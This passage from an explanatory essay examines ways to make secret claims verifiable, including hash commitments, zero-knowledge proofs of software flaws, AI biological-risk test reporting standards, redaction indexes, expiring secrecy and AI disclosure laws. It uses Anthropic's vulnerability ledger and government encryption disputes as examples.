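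Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed only 202. Without the ledger, nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference. Anthropic later lowered three of its totals after finding that many of the reported flaws were duplicates.

The best evidence that a flaw is real usually comes from the people who fix it. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, confirmed a flaw that Anthropic had reported in Firecracker, a program that keeps different customers' software apart on shared machines (AWS 2026). Amazon released corrected versions and thanked Anthropic, but said that the flaw affected no AWS service and that the feature involved was off by default. Anthropic rates the flaw "high" on its list, so a real flaw with a serious rating may still endanger few people.

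Severity ratings depend heavily on who gives them. By November, outside security firms had agreed that 96% of the ledger flaws Claude rated high or critical deserved one of those ratings. In Garrity's earlier sample of flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The two samples are different, but the maintainers know best how people use their software.

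Outsiders also need to know how Anthropic chose the findings it shows. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether impressive examples are typical without knowing how often the model raises false alarms. Anthropic now reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But they had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

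Letting an outsider choose which hashed findings to reveal would largely prevent a company from showing only its sound ones. Suppose a company publishes hashes of 1,000 findings, of which 100 are worthless. If an outsider picks 30 at random, the chance that all 30 are sound is about 4%. The company could show unpatched findings privately to a cleared reviewer, who would then publish how many were sound.

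### Zero-knowledge proofs

A hash shows that a secret document exists, while a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours, though they look identical to the friend. The friend holds the balls behind their back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

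A video of this exchange would not convince anyone else, because you and your friend could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Some zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation, but others produce a file that anyone can check.

For software, the statement might be "I know a video file that makes this version of FFmpeg write outside its proper memory." The researcher runs the program on the secret file, converts each step of the run into equations, and proves that they all hold. The checker learns that such a file exists without seeing it.

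*Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a tool for making these proofs. It was designed for a common dilemma in security research, where publishing a flaw exposes users to attack, but a company that hears about it privately may ignore it. The researchers used the tool to prove that older versions of real programs, including FFmpeg and OpenSSL, contained known flaws. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which had let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers.

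The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for this work through a programme called SIEVE. DARPA (2021) suggested that a researcher could use such a proof to convince a software maker that a bug was real without revealing so much that the maker no longer had to pay for it. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) describes another SIEVE team, which included the cryptographer Matthew Green and planned to give researchers software for proving that a flaw could be exploited. David Archer of Galois, the company that built Cheesecloth, said in its *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* that the proofs had little practical use when SIEVE began but could do some very useful things by the end.

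A proof covers only the exact statement it was written to prove. It could show that a program has a flaw without showing whether anyone uses the affected feature, which was the important question about Firecracker. A mistake in translating the program into equations could also let someone "prove" a flaw that doesn't exist. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* presents the tool as a way to pressure companies while protecting users, but criminals could use the same technique to show buyers that an attack works before selling it.

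Mathematicians have also begun to hide results in this way. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff reports that Google kept a quantum computing breakthrough secret to prevent misuse, and that the secrecy backfired.

Anthropic and OpenAI might not need a formal zero-knowledge proof to show that they could break an elliptic curve. An outsider could create a new public key and ask them to find the matching private key. If they succeeded, the outsider would know that the companies had a working attack, but not how it worked. This test would require enough computing power to run the attack, perhaps on a smaller curve. It would also confirm which kind of encryption was weak, which officials had declined to say. None of these methods helps when the claim itself is secret, as it often is for a codebreaking agency.

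Claims about biological risk are much harder to prove in this way. A computer can check whether a file makes a program write outside its memory, but not whether an AI model would "significantly help" a novice make a biological weapon, because that depends on what the novice already knows, what goes wrong in the laboratory and how much help counts as significant. A developer could in principle prove that a model scored 80 out of 100 on a fixed test, although doing so for a very large model would take an enormous amount of computing. Experts would still have to judge whether that score meant danger. A mathematical proof also couldn't confirm Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4, because that claim was about the company's own uncertainty.

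### Reporting what the tests involved

Developers can make claims about a model's biological risks easier to judge by reporting their tests in more detail. In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Under the standard, developers should explain which danger a test concerns and what result would suggest that the model is or isn't dangerous. They should also describe how they scored the answers, which version of the model they tested, how uncertain the scores are and how human experts did on the same questions.

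These details can change what a result means. For example, a developer's claim that its model is safe because it scored 50% on a virology test would look weaker if readers learned that experts scored 22%, or that the developer had tested the model with its safeguards on. A good report lets outsiders find such weaknesses without seeing dangerous answers. But STREAM only sets standards for reporting, so a developer could meet it in full while using tests that are too easy. Readers would also still depend on the developer to report the scores honestly.

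Researchers can also publish the design of a test and keep the questions and answers secret. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues did this in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. OpenAI did not own the test, so it could not have made the questions easier or harder to suit its case. The result doesn't show that o3 could guide a novice through real laboratory work.

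When the answers are secret, a developer that marks its own test could change the marking scheme after seeing the results. To prevent suspicion of this, the developer could publish a hash of the questions and marking scheme before the test. It could then show the originals to an independent evaluator, who would check them against the hash.

When a document contains passages that would be dangerous to publish, its owner can release the rest, mark each deletion, and give the reason for it. The US Freedom of Information Act generally requires agencies to show how much they have deleted and which legal exemption they relied on. In lawsuits under the act, courts often require the agency to list the documents it withheld and justify withholding each one. This list is called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. A requester can then challenge one deletion instead of the agency's secrecy in general.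 The list doesn't prove that the reasons are true. An agency can still hide an embarrassing page by labeling it a matter of national security, though someone who later reads the page can see that the label was false.

### Secrecy with an end date

An end date for secrecy makes a secret claim riskier for a dishonest speaker. In the earlier example, a claim of secret proof raised a listener's belief only from 30% to 44%, because officials also made such claims 50% of the time when there was no threat. If that figure fell to 20% because officials expected the file to open in five years, the same claim would raise belief to 66%, even before the listener saw the file.

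The rule works only if officials can't easily postpone the date. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information told officials to set a date or event for declassifying each secret, usually within 25 years. It also allowed agencies to keep older documents secret for several reasons, including the harm that release could do to American codemaking and codebreaking. Some of the evidence that outsiders most wanted in the encryption dispute could therefore have stayed secret.

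Details of software flaws can be released much sooner. Anthropic says the industry usually publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter periods for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. The company aims to share details after 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch appears if that is sooner. It will generally withhold the full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users have time to install it.

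The policy also allows 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress, and Anthropic may change a deadline if a repair is unusually complex. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found in June that ten unrevealed findings had passed the 90-day deadline then in force. These exceptions might have covered all ten, but the ledger listed no reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell an extension from a missed deadline. Anthropic could easily publish a reason and a new date with each delay.

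If very strict deadlines forced Anthropic to publish flaws before they were patched, the details would prove its claims but also give attackers a long list of targets. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, though many of the reports were recent.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each written rules on how much AI developers should disclose about severe risks. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

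| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Much the same as California | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Give to officials | Summaries of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Similar summaries | The full framework and a detailed report on each model |
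| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Redact from public documents | Trade secrets and matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar grounds | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The two state laws apply these duties in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California requires a developer that redacts a document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions. The state also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though that would be a small sum to a company with billions in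 revenue.

The European code gives officials more information than it gives the public. Developers must send detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office, including at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. Five examples are too few to measure how often a model gives dangerous answers, but random selection prevents a developer from choosing the most reassuring ones. Citizens still have to trust the AI Office, much as Americans had to trust the committees that heard the NSA's secret briefings.

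All three sets of rules bind developers, not the governments that restrict them. The rules would not have required US officials to give Anthropic written evidence when ordering it to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, or to tell the public in December which encryption was weak.

### Matching the practice to the doubt

People who doubt a secret claim may suspect that the evidence doesn't exist, is false, or is true but trivial. They may also accept that the danger is grave but think the proposed control is the wrong response. In 1996, for example, proof that the NSA could not read a cipher would not have shown that export controls kept the cipher away from foreign armies.

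Technical proofs can't settle that last doubt, because it concerns the control's drawbacks and alternatives as well as the danger. Reports can help if the developer states in advance which test results would lead to which restrictions, so that outsiders can argue about the rule and check whether the developer followed it. A gist of the evidence can also help the people bound by a control to suggest a milder one.

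| Practice | Does the evidence exist? | Is it true? | Is it grave? | Does it justify this control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes, though it may be worthless | Only after it is opened and tested | Only after it is opened | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes, for the exact statement | Partly, if the statement covers the damage | No |
| Redactions marked with reasons | Partly | No | No | No, but people can contest each reason |
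| Minimum contents for test reports | On the developer's word | Partly | Partly | Partly, if the report links results to restrictions |
| Public test design with secret answers | Yes, if an independent evaluator sees the answers | Yes, if that evaluator repeats the test | Partly | No |
| Secrecy with an end date | Later | Later | Later | Too late for people already bound |
| Full reports to officials | Yes, to the officials | Partly, if they can test the claims | Partly | Partly, if they publish their reasoning |
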